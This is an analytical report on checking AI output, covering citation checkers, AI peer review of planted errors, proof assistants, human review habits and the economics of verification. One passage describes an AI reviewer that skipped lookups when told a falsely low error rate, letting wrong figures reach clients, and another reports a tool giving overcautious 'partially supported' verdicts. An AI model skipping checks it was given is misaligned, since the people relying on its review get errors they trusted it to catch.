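*CiteCheck* (2026) describes a typical way to compare a reference with the published record. A program uses fixed rules to split the reference into title, authors, year and identifiers, or a language model if the rules fail. It then searches for the closest real publication, and a model scores the match from 0 to 10. A high score means the reference is accurate, a middling one suggests a real paper with wrong details, and a low one suggests that the reference was invented. Mistakes can start at the splitting step. *GhostCite* (2026) points out that citation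 formats vary even between individual papers and that extracting text from a PDF adds errors.

Checkers differ enormously in how many good references they flag. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested 13 independent checkers on a mixture of real references and altered or invented ones. Twelve were language models working from memory, and one only looked up each reference's DOI, a standard identifier for publications. They also tried models with access to databases, and a two-stage checker of their own. These are some of the results:

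| Checker | Bad references caught | Good references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with databases | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| Two-stage checker | 99.0% | 3.7% |

With database access, GPT-5.1 caught more bad references but also flagged more good ones, because it tended to reject a reference as soon as one lookup found no match. In a report with forty references, nearly all of them good, it would flag about 19. Most of the models without database access also flagged too many papers published after their training data ended.

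The two-stage checker would flag one or two. It applies fixed rules to every reference and passes only the uncertain ones to a model. Kim and colleagues developed those rules alongside the test, so they regard the checker's score as an upper limit. On a second set of references from the same benchmark, the checker flagged 5.8% of the good ones. Most of the good references also came from major machine learning conferences, which databases cover well, so the checker would probably raise more false alarms in fields with poorer coverage.

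Naser proposes filtering references without a database by sending the same request to several models and keeping only the references that at least three of them return. There are so many possible titles that models seldom invent the same one. Database checks confirmed 95.6% of the references that three or more models gave, compared with 87.4% for two models and 16.5% for one. Asking one model three times also helped. Database checks confirmed 88.9% of the references that appeared in at least two of the three answers, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared only once.

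Of the references the filter kept, 95.6% were real, but this figure doesn't measure the share of fakes it caught. It may also be too high, because some prompts listed real papers to choose from, which made the models much more likely to agree on those papers. The filter discards real references that only one model produces, and on a specialised subject those may be the most useful. Where a good database exists, looking up each reference is a better check.

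The wording of a reference gives some clues about whether it is real. Naser trained a classifier on features such as the number of authors and the length of the title. Unconfirmed references named fewer authors, and only 5% used "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones. Given one real reference and one unconfirmed one, the classifier ranks the unconfirmed one as more suspicious about 88% of the time. The figure fell to an average of 83% for models missing from the training data, and to 67% for Kimi K2.5. This is good enough to decide which references to look up first, but not to reject any.

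### Whether the quotation is exact

A program that has the source text can compare a quotation with it word by word, which people do badly. For LePhantomCite, Liu and colleagues replaced one or two words in real quotations with synonyms, and GPT-5 with search caught 95.2% of the changes. The agents also found more than ten errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs. One brief, for example, misquoted a statute's "jurisdiction of" as "jurisdiction over".

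GPT-5 did much worse when a citation gave the wrong page. It caught 18.2% of these errors in the earlier summary and 52.8% in the later paper, mostly because it lacked access to the correct page numbers. The official page numbers of many opinions are available only through Westlaw and LexisNexis, and about a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. A better model could not supply the missing numbers. Free databases can also be closed to software. Canada's free database of court decisions, CanLII, has nearly complete coverage since 2001, but Liu and colleagues report that it does not allow AI agents to use it.

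Access to scientific papers varies by field. The tool that Mocan and colleagues built for peer reviewers found the full text of 57.6% of references overall. It found 86% in both computer science and physics, 52% in mathematics and 35% in biomedicine. About 7% of the files it downloaded were the wrong paper. A university library could supply many of the missing texts, if its licences allow automated reading.

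### Whether the source supports the claim

To check whether a source supports a claim, a program has to find the relevant passage and then decide whether it backs the claim. Both steps can go wrong. When Mocan and colleagues' tool searched abstracts, its top three results included the right passage 98% of the time, compared with 68% when it searched full papers. In a separate comparison on 100 claims, its model reached the right verdict on 73% when the researchers supplied the relevant passages and on 64% when it used passages the tool had found.

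In another test, which ran the whole process on eight manuscripts, the tool's verdicts matched a human annotator's 71% of the time. Most of the mismatches were overcautious verdicts. The tool rated 25 of 118 claims "partially supported" where the annotator chose "supported". These mistakes waste a reviewer's time but do not let errors through.

The legal results show a similar trade-off. GPT-5 with search caught 83.2% of the cases that a text misrepresented, but only 40.8% of its flags were right. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran Claude Opus 4.8, 76.1% of its flags were right, but it caught only 62.8% of errors of all kinds, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong in ordinary briefs with fewer errors.

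GPT-5 also used up the 30 steps Liu and colleagues allowed per text on 29.5% of the texts, often after repeating searches that had already failed. Over a third of the missed errors they analysed were ones it never got to. The typical text had only two case citations, while the longest brief they collected had more than a thousand.

The automated judge in Fan and colleagues' test did better on research claims. It agreed with people 88% of the time about whether a source supported a claim, close to the 92.5% rate at which the two people agreed with each other.

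### Whether the whole argument is sound

A paper can cite every source correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Nobody has a complete list of the errors in real papers, so researchers plant errors and count how many an AI reviewer finds.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems catch errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. The best system was GPT-5.5 running in an open-source tool that reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary. This system caught 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% when GPT-5.5 read the whole paper from a single prompt. The best system caught 85.2% of flaws in experiments but only 47.3% of small changes to formulas and numbers.

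Litvak (2026) found similar results in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, which tested eleven systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system, again GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. AI models generated the errors for Nguyen and colleagues' test, so those errors may be of a kind that AI reviewers notice. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly all the errors, and the final set is deliberately harder. The catch rate of about 70% therefore applies only to these tests.

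These tests also provide little evidence about false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and at most a small share concerned the planted errors. The others could be real problems in the original papers or mistakes by the model. In *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), people examined 316 errors that a GPT-5 checker had reported in published AI papers and found that 263 (83.2%) were real. The same checker caught 60% of 90 planted errors.

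That 83.2% partly reflects how common mistakes are in AI papers. The checker reported an average of 4.7 per paper, most of them minor. Bianchi and colleagues also chose papers in which it had reported at least one potentially serious mistake. In papers with fewer mistakes, a larger share of its reports would be false alarms.

### Human and machine time

Software is far cheaper than people at all of these checks. Fan and colleagues' two annotators took around ten hours to extract and label a little over 120 claims. The paper is unclear about whether they spent ten hours each or ten hours combined, so the pace was either five minutes per claim or two and a half. For about as many claims, the automated judge's web searches cost 11 cents. With model fees included, the judge cost about a third as much as an OpenAI model with web search doing the same job, and the two took roughly the same time.

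Mocan and colleagues' tool took a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, or about ten seconds per claim, and spent most of that time fetching papers. GPT-5.5 reviewed each of Litvak's papers for about 30 cents, or 4 cents per planted error caught. Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing service, cost about $50 per paper and $8.77 per error, though it caught some errors the other systems missed.

People still have to review whatever the software flags or cannot check. Suppose a manuscript has 60 cited claims and the tool can fetch the sources for 35 of them, its average rate. If it wrongly flags good claims at the same rate as in the eight manuscripts, it will raise about seven false alarms. A reviewer then has to read those seven claims and the 25 without sources. At five minutes each, that takes about two hours and forty minutes, instead of five hours for all 60. Any real errors flagged would add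 a little more. In this example, missing sources take up over three times as much of the reviewer's time as false alarms do, so better access to sources would save more time than a better model.

### False alarms when errors are rare

False alarms matter more as errors become rarer. If a share p of references is bad, and a checker catches a share h of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, the share of its flags that are right is

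p × h / [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

For a checker that catches 95% of bad references and flags 1% of good ones, a batch of 1,000 references would give these results:

| Share of references that are bad | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 190 | 8 | 96% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 10 | 9% |

At five minutes per flag, the time needed to review the flags falls from more than 16 hours to under one at the lowest error rate. Checking all 1,000 references by hand would take 83 hours. Most of the remaining review time would go to roughly ten false alarms, and further improving the model that wrote the references would not reduce that time.

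The checker would also make errors more common among the references a person reviews. If 0.1% of all references are bad, about one in eleven flagged references would be bad, compared with one in a thousand on the whole list. In the 2005 search experiment, people missed 30% of targets when 1% of images contained one, and 16% when 10% did. If the same rates applied here, the checker and the reviewer together would catch about 80% of bad references, while a person checking the whole list alone would probably catch 70% at most.

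Few real checkers have a false-alarm rate as low as 1%. If 0.1% of references were bad, Kim and colleagues' two-stage checker would flag about 38 references in a thousand, and one of those would be bad. Claude Opus 4.7, working from memory, would flag about 155, and again about one would be bad. Kim and colleagues conclude that whether a checker is practical depends more on its false-alarm rate than on the share of errors it catches.

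Running a different check on the flagged references would help. If it also caught 95% of bad references and wrongly flagged 10% of good ones, and its mistakes were independent of the original checker's, 47% of the references flagged by both would be bad, up from 9% with the original checker alone. In practice, both checks often make the same mistake, such as flagging a genuine paper that is missing from every database.

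A false alarm can also harm an author. The organisers of ICLR 2026, a major AI conference, used an automated checker and rejected papers without peer review if they had confirmed fake references. Kim and colleagues say the organisers reported a significant rate of false alarms, and argue that a person should check every flag.

### Whether AI checkers share the same blind spots

An AI checker that looks something up is unlikely to miss the same errors as the AI that made them, because a database record does not depend on what a model remembers. This common objection to AI checking is more serious when the checker has to judge an argument, and AI checkers do catch a smaller share of stronger models' errors.

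The planted-error tests give a rough measure of how often checkers miss the same errors. Each of the six models in Nguyen and colleagues' test caught between 33.0% and 71.6% of the errors. All six missed the same 16.7% of errors, whereas fewer than 1% would have got past all of them if the models had missed errors independently.

Some of that overlap may come from the test. When Nguyen and colleagues inspected 40 planted errors by hand, they judged that two were not errors and five were ambiguous, or 17.5% in all. If similar cases make up much of what every model missed, the models share fewer blind spots than they appear to. Some errors may also be hard for any reader to find.

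Litvak's results support the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 missed 29 of the 100 errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 40, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 58 and Refine.ink missed 43. If their misses were independent, about three errors would have got past all four, but seven got past all eleven systems. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. Combining different systems helps, but much less than it would if they failed independently, and it doesn't help with omissions that none of them notices.

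Models from the same developer may share more errors than models from different developers. For each pair of models, Naser divided the number of titles both cited by the number either cited. Most pairs scored between 0.15 and 0.25, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano scored 0.54. The titles include real papers, so this is only indirect evidence of shared errors, but it is a reason to choose a checker from a different developer than the model that wrote the text.

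Human and AI reviewers notice different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI reviews of 70 conference papers with the official human reviews. By the same kind of measure, the overlap between the paragraphs people commented on and those AI systems commented on was only 0.23. People wrote only 39% of all comments, but 80% of those about a paper as a whole, such as whether its idea was new. A human reviewer who leaves the formulas and tables to software could spend more time on these broader questions.

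### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, programs called proof assistants can check arguments without sharing the blind spots of language models. They require every definition and every step of an argument to be in a formal language. A small core of the program tests whether each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it looks.

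AI has made such proofs much quicker to write. Anthropic's "Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2" (November 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the company published in September. Axiom Math's "Formalizing the Enormous Theorem" (October 2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to do the same for the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof of the classification runs to about 15,000 pages, and Axiom Math reports that formalizing it exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

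A reader who trusts the proof assistant can skip nearly all of a proof, but still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. For Fermat's Last Theorem, it should mean that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Writing that formally takes one line and a few standard definitions. The classification of finite simple groups takes more work to check, because its statement lists several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, and the reader has to check that each one is defined correctly.

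Few other fields can work this way, because most claims are about the world and do not follow from definitions. A computer can recalculate the averages in a trial of a blood pressure drug, but it can't prove that the patients took the pills. Other claims use words with no exact definition. Two careful lawyers may disagree about whether a case supports an argument, and they could also dispute any formal rule meant to settle the question.

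Software comes closest to fully automated checking. Engineers can prove that a program meets a formal specification, and this should become practical for more programs as proofs become easier to produce. But someone still has to write the specification and check that it covers what users need. This is manageable for a sorting routine, which has to return the same items in the right order, but much harder for a hospital's booking system, where staff may discover a missing requirement only after they start using it.

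## How much checking people do and how much is worth doing

Automated checks prevent errors only if people run them and act on the results. Judging from logs, most people who read AI answers seldom open the sources, and programmers now write far fewer review comments per line of code than they did two years ago. Some of this is neglect, but skipping a check can also be sensible, because checking takes time and many errors do little harm.

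### How often people open the sources

The lowest figure comes from web search. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), Google showed an AI Overview, a summary above the ordinary results, on about 18% of searches. Users clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on ordinary results in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. Part of that difference may be because Google shows summaries for questions that need little further reading.

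People looked at more references in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of several chatbots. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking on one. Most participants were satisfied with the answers, even those from systems with less accurate references.

Even researchers rarely seem to open the papers that an AI report cites. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed logs from Asta, a research assistant that can write a report with citations. Users opened at least one cited paper from 5.5% of the reports that an AI judge rated as high quality and 3.8% of those it rated as low quality. The clicks probably reflect interest more than suspicion, since the weaker reports should have had more clicks if people opened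 papers mainly because they doubted a claim.

They also miss some checking, because users can click a citation in Asta to read extracts from the paper on a card. Users opened these cards 27% more often by their fourth query than on their first. But the typical session lasted eight minutes, including about two minutes waiting for the report, which left most people too little time to check more than one or two sources.

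### How closely programmers review code

Software projects keep better records of checking than most workplaces do. A programmer proposes a change in a *pull request*, and a colleague normally reviews it before it becomes part of the program.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied pull requests from 224 organisations with AI projects on GitHub. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code the median regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. Human comments per line fell to 46% of their early-2024 rate on code with no sign of AI use, and to 36% on code with such signs.

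Multiplying the growth in code by the fall in the comment rate suggests that total comments per contributor rose by only about 10% to 30%. Reviewers seem to have spread slightly more effort over almost three times as much code. This estimate is rough because the number of comments doesn't measure hours spent reviewing, and the comment rate covers only pull requests that a person reviewed. AI-written code may also contain more routine material that needs no comment.

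Some code changes now get no human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had set out to double its output. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The study found no sudden drop in quality, but one of its measures was bug fixes in the two weeks after a change, and some faults take longer to appear.

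AI-written changes at the company took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than other changes by the same author in the same month. This elapsed time includes waiting, so reviewers may not have worked 20% longer. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a literature review, cites data from the vendor Faros on 22,000 developers, in which review time grew several times faster than individual productivity.

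*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that 69% of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write. Among developers, 63% compared the result with the requirements, 56% inspected the changed lines, and only 38% relied on automated tests.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Trials can show whether AI still saves time after people review its work, because they measure the total time a task takes. The best-known trial, from early 2025 and now mainly of historical interest, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In a later experiment, METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, estimated that ten of the original developers were 18% faster with AI and that 47 new ones were 4% faster. The 95% ranges run from 38% faster to 9% slower for the original developers and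 from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones, so both estimates are compatible with no effect.

METR considers the new estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some also worked on other things while an agent ran, which made their time hard to record.

METR has since tried methods that require fewer resources. In one analysis, an AI judge used transcripts from seven METR staff to estimate how long their tasks would have taken without AI. METR calculated a time savings factor of between 1.5 and 13, which it treats as a soft upper bound. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overestimate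 the benefit. None of these figures measures checking time separately, but they suggest that checking no longer cancels out the time AI saves in programming.

Surveys by software vendors give worse figures. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports a survey by Sage, which sells accounting software, in which 48% of finance professionals said they spent at least 15 hours a week on verification and 19% said more than 30, which is most of a working week. In a survey by Foxit, executives said that AI saved them 4.6 hours a week and that they spent 4.3 hours validating its output. People are poor at estimating such hours, and these vendors have products to sell, so forecasters should give the surveys little weight.

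The studies that measure checking time directly are small. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a pilot in which three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own writing, but their reviews took no less time, because they were responsible for every statement and still had to verify each one.

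### When a check is worth making

A check is worth making if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

p × h × L > c

A check is worth doing when p × h × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the item is wrong, h is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the cost of the check. Checking is therefore not worth doing when the error rate is below c / (h × L).

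Suppose a check costs $2, which is five minutes of work at $24 an hour. If it catches 90% of errors and each error caught avoids a $500 loss, checking stops paying below an error rate of 2 / (0.9 × 500), or about 0.44%. That is one error in 225 items. Changing the assumptions moves the threshold:

| Cost of check | Share of errors caught | Loss avoided | Checking stops paying below |
|---|---|---|---|
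| $2 | 90% | $500 | 0.44% |
| $2 | 90% | $5,000 | 0.044% |
| $2 | 90% | $50 | 4.4% |
| $2 | 45% | $500 | 0.89% |
| $0.02 | 90% | $500 | 0.0044% |

When the stakes are ten times higher, errors have to be ten times rarer before checking stops being worthwhile. Halving the share of errors people catch doubles that threshold error rate, because each check then prevents half as much harm. If people catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, the value of a check falls faster than the error rate. This is a reason to improve checks as well as to do fewer of them, since the errors a poor check misses still do harm. A software lookup that costs two cents is worth running at almost any error rate.

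The loss avoided should exclude the cost of the repair. At $24 an hour, a fifteen-minute repair costs $6, which is small compared with a $500 loss but exceeds the benefit of catching a $5 error. The cost of the check should include time spent on false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 5% of good items and each false alarm costs $6 to resolve, the cost rises from $2 to about $2.30 and the threshold from 0.44% to 0.51%.

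By this rule, people who ignore the sources under a Google summary may be acting sensibly. If a wrong answer about a film costs someone $1 and opening a source takes a minute of their time, worth 40 cents, checking is worth doing only if the answer has at least a 44% chance of being wrong. Ignoring the sources would be reckless if the question were about a drug dose.

By contrast, an attorney who could face a bill like the $39,000 one in New York should spend $2 to check each citation unless fewer than about one in 17,500 is false. If courts notice only a tenth of false citations, the threshold is still about one in 1,750. A lawyer can seldom show that a model is that reliable for a particular kind of brief, so checking every citation remains worthwhile.

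### Why random checks should continue

The rule depends on knowing the error rate, and someone who stops checking also stops learning what it is. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. When Lijo told the model that the error rate was 3% when it was really 30%, the model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. A wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when Lijo gave the model the true rate. Skipping checks saved 21 minutes per draft, but the missed errors added an average of 135 minutes, because each one took 600 minutes to fix. Lijo wrote these times into the model's instructions, so people might not behave the same way.

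Lijo recommends that reviewers stop only after completing a certain number of checks in a row without finding an error, and uses the rule of three to set that number. For a threshold of 0.44%, it is about 675 checks, which cost $1,350 at $2 each. If the loss per error is $5,000, it is 6,750 checks, which cost $13,500.

Random checks should continue after that, because the error rate can rise with a new model or a new use. Suppose an organisation receives 100,000 references a year, of which 0.2% are bad. With the $2 check and $500 loss, checking them all would cost $200,000 but avoid only $90,000 of losses. Checking a random 2% would cost $4,000 a year and find about one bad reference every three months.

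If the error rate then rises to 2%, checkers will find about three errors a month in the sample, and the organisation will soon notice. Checking everything would now avoid $900,000 of losses a year for the same $200,000. If the organisation had stopped sampling, it might not have discovered the change until the losses appeared. The sample has to be random, because checking only suspicious items overstates the error rate and misses new kinds of error that nobody suspects.

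People can also check a sample of the work to see whether anyone understands it. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick pieces of AI research and question the people responsible, who must explain them without AI help. If those people could not explain a quarter of their projects, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such project. If they could not explain 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. Nobody has yet tried this at a leading AI company.

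### Knowing which outputs are doubtful

Checking some items can be worthwhile even when the average error rate is too low to justify checking them all. Suppose 0.4% of references are bad, just below the 0.44% threshold, but a tenth of the references come from an obscure field where 3.1% are bad, compared with 0.1% of the rest. For every thousand references, checking only the hundred from that field costs $200 and avoids about $1,400 of losses.

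A model that can identify its doubtful answers makes this kind of selection possible. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much human review such selection saves. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. The researchers accepted answers above a chosen level and assumed that a person would review the rest. They used half the cases to set that level and the other half to test it.

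GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly without review and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%, so accuracy alone barely distinguishes them. To reach the target of 76% reliability after review, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

The reliability of the person and the AI together is

R = (1 − e) × a + e × r

where e is the share of answers reviewed, a is the accuracy of the answers accepted without review, and r is the reviewer's accuracy, which Chatrath and colleagues set at 90%. Solving for a shows that about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's. Sonnet 5's confidence did more to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one of each, it was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, and GPT-5.4 about 60%.

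The final reliability was 85.6% for Sonnet 5 and 82.8% for GPT-5.4, both above the target. Chatrath and colleagues aimed for 81% when they chose the confidence levels, to allow for chance differences between the two halves of the data. Reviewers picking answers at random would have had to review almost half of either system's answers to reach 81%. Using the system's confidence to pick answers saved about two fifths of that reviewing for Sonnet 5 and about a fifth for GPT-5.4.

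Across the 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation (−0.12) with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Making a model more accurate therefore may not make its confidence a better guide to its mistakes. How finely a model grades its confidence also matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and no cut-off short of reviewing everything met the target.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the general point. No clinicians reviewed the answers, and the doubtful cases might be hard for people too. Sonnet 5 would meet the target if reviewers were right 68% of the time, but for GPT-5.4 they would have to be right 81% of the time. The target is also low for medicine. At 85% reliability, people had to review more than 90% of every system's answers, so using confidence to choose which answers to review saved very little work.

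### AI flags in food-benefit payments

Reviewers save more time if they know where in a case to look as well as which case to open. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states whose overpayments and underpayments come to 6% or more of benefits will have to pay part of the programme's cost. States can catch mistakes by having experienced staff review cases before paying benefits.

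The simulation compared two ways of directing those reviews. A statistical risk score identifies households that are likely to have an error but doesn't show where it is. An AI flag points to a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that differs from the payslip. In the combined method, reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest households, and then search unflagged cases for other errors.

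Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the combined method brought 26 below it, risk scores alone brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19. In jurisdictions where both the combined method and risk scores alone succeeded, the median cost of review was about seven times as high with risk scores alone as with the combined method. AI flags alone were not enough in Massachusetts, because AI can't find income that an applicant never reported.

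The simulation involved no AI system, and much of the advantage follows from its assumptions. In the simulation, checking a flag takes five minutes, 80% of flags are real, and reviewers correct 80% of the real ones, so each correction takes about eight minutes. Searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and fixes the errors there half the time. If one part in ten contains an error, each correction made by searching takes 200 minutes.

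Chohlas-Wood varied many of the assumptions, and the combined method stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions, but did not vary the share of flags that are real on its own. If only 10% of flags were real, each correction would take more than an hour. A state could measure this share cheaply in a pilot before relying on the savings.

### Rules that make authors pay

The person who decides whether to check often bears only part of the loss from an error. Suppose a bad reference in print would cost the author $50 and readers another $450, and a $2 check catches 90% of errors. Checking is worth it for the author only if more than 4.4% of references are bad, but for the author and readers combined it is worth it above 0.44%. If 2% are bad, the author will skip a check that would save them all a combined average of $7 per reference, after the cost of checking.

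A penalty can close this gap, but only if someone is likely to find the error. For example, arXiv penalises authors for invented references. If an author would pay $5,000 to avoid the penalty and arXiv catches one fake in ten, the author's expected loss rises by $500, and checking is worthwhile if the error rate is above about 0.4%. If arXiv catches one in a hundred, the threshold rises to 2.2%, and the author in the example will still skip checking. Since most false references have passed arXiv's moderation, better detection may do more than harsher penalties.

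arXiv has also limited the number of papers it has to handle. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026, according to arXiv (October 2026), in "Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI". From 1 October, each submitter could post only two papers a month. Submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, as Times Higher Education (November 2026) reported in "Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap". That is an increase of about 4%, compared with an average of about 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too little to judge the cap by, and submissions might have risen more without it. But a limit on each submitter does little about growth in the number of submitters, and coauthors can take turns.

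STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, asks authors to show that they understand their work. Its 2027 rules limit each author to five submissions and require a video of an author explaining each paper ("STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies", STOC 2027 program committee, 2026). Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so a bad paper can also damage their reputations. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions, while the public list in "STOC 2027 Submissions" (November 2026) had 1,665. The rules evidently did not prevent an increase, though they may have discouraged some papers.

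Whether the videos reduce the total work depends on how many weak papers they deter. Suppose a paper normally takes three reviewers four hours each, and a video takes an author four hours to make but saves each reviewer one hour. If no papers are deterred, the videos mostly shift work from reviewers to authors, saving reviewers three hours per paper but raising the total by one. If the requirement deters 20 of every 100 papers, total time falls from 1,200 hours without videos to 1,040 with them.

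Court sanctions work in a similar way. When a judge orders a lawyer who filed false citations to pay the opponents who found them, the lawyer bears the cost, but the opponents have already done the work. Sanctions reduce the total work only if they lead other lawyers to check citations before filing, when the author can often settle a doubtful one in minutes and nobody has relied on it yet.

Reviewers can still have a lot of work when submissions are limited. In 2026, the organisers of unitaryHACK, an open-source programming event, limited each participant to four open pull requests at a time to reduce low-quality AI submissions. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) reports that five of the ten project maintainers who responded to a survey had more work than they had expected. They described spending time explaining rejections and finding out how participants had used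 AI.

Tools meant to help reviewers can have the same effect. After projects adopted an AI code reviewer, their maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each, or about 25% more comments in total, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). The tool may have saved contributors time, but it did not reduce the maintainers' workload. AI flags in food-benefit cases could likewise save staff time while making applicants send in more documents. Chohlas-Wood's simulation leaves out this extra work for applicants.

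Total checking time falls when one early check replaces many later ones. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes a university course in which producing and checking a week's AI study materials took about 30 minutes, most of it spent on checking. Over five weeks, that was two and a half hours, or 1.8 minutes per student. With 300 students, the same work would have taken half a minute per student. These times are one person's estimates, but the students could not have checked the material themselves in 1.8 minutes each.

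## Projections of the human checking burden

People will spend less total time checking AI output only if the time spent on each piece falls faster than the amount of output grows. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that AI agents will soon do far more work than people can check. Others expect software to do most of the checking, and people to stop checking tools that rarely fail.

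### A falling cost and a limited supply of checkers

Catalini, Hui and Wu give every task two costs. The *cost to automate* is the cost of having an agent do the task:

cost to automate = H / [K × (A + P)]

H measures the task's complexity, K is the available computing power, and A and P are the public and private knowledge that AI can use. More computing power makes every task cheaper to automate.

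The *cost to verify* is the cost of having a person make sure the result is right:

cost to verify = w × t / S

The checker's wage is w, the checker's experience is S, and the time before the truth about the result emerges is t. A compiler reports a mistake in milliseconds, whereas a start-up investment may take years to fail. Somebody is responsible for the outcome during those years, and Catalini, Hui and Wu count that responsibility as a cost, so their cost to verify includes more than the time a person spends checking.

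In Catalini, Hui and Wu's model, agents take over a task when automating it costs less than a person's wage, and people can afford to check the task when verifying it costs less than a set budget. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, agents are cheaper on 70, people can afford to check 50, and 40 are in both groups. The *verifiable share* is 40%. The *measurability gap*, the paper's main measure of risk, is 70 minus 50, or 20 points. This is less than the 30 tasks that are cheaper to automate but too expensive to check, because the gap also subtracts ten tasks that people could afford to check but agents can't yet do cheaply.

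As computing power grows, agents become cheaper on all 100 tasks, but people can still afford to check only 50. That number may fall, because people gain experience by doing the work, and automation leaves junior staff with less of it to do. In the simplest version of the model, halving the time people spend practising eventually halves their experience and doubles the cost of a check. Hiring more experienced checkers may not help, because someone with twice the experience might check in half the time but charge three times as much per hour, which makes each check 50% more expensive.

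Catalini, Hui and Wu expect firms to use agents even for tasks whose output people can't check. A firm gets all the savings but bears only part of the harm from mistakes. Careful checking also produces tools and knowledge that competitors can use, so each firm has a reason to leave it to the others. If customers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, the unchecked work will displace the checked work because it is cheaper. Expert checking would continue mainly where mistakes are expensive for the firm, as in health care, finance and defence, and even there people would check only samples.

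This conclusion depends heavily on how the model is set up. Computing power lowers the cost to automate but does not appear in the formula for the cost to verify, so agents are bound to produce more than people can check as computing power grows. Neither formula includes the error rate. Only verified work adds to output in the model, so a correct but unchecked answer adds nothing. The model shows how a shortage of checkers could arise, but it can't show when that will happen or how much harm it will do.

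In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that the need to check AI output will keep productivity growth modest. He points out that checking an AI's work takes the same expertise that the AI was supposed to replace. Part of his evidence is the early-2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers, a result that probably no longer holds. A more recent example is an emergency court motion from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained made-up citations. Opposing lawyers found them, although the firm had its own review process.

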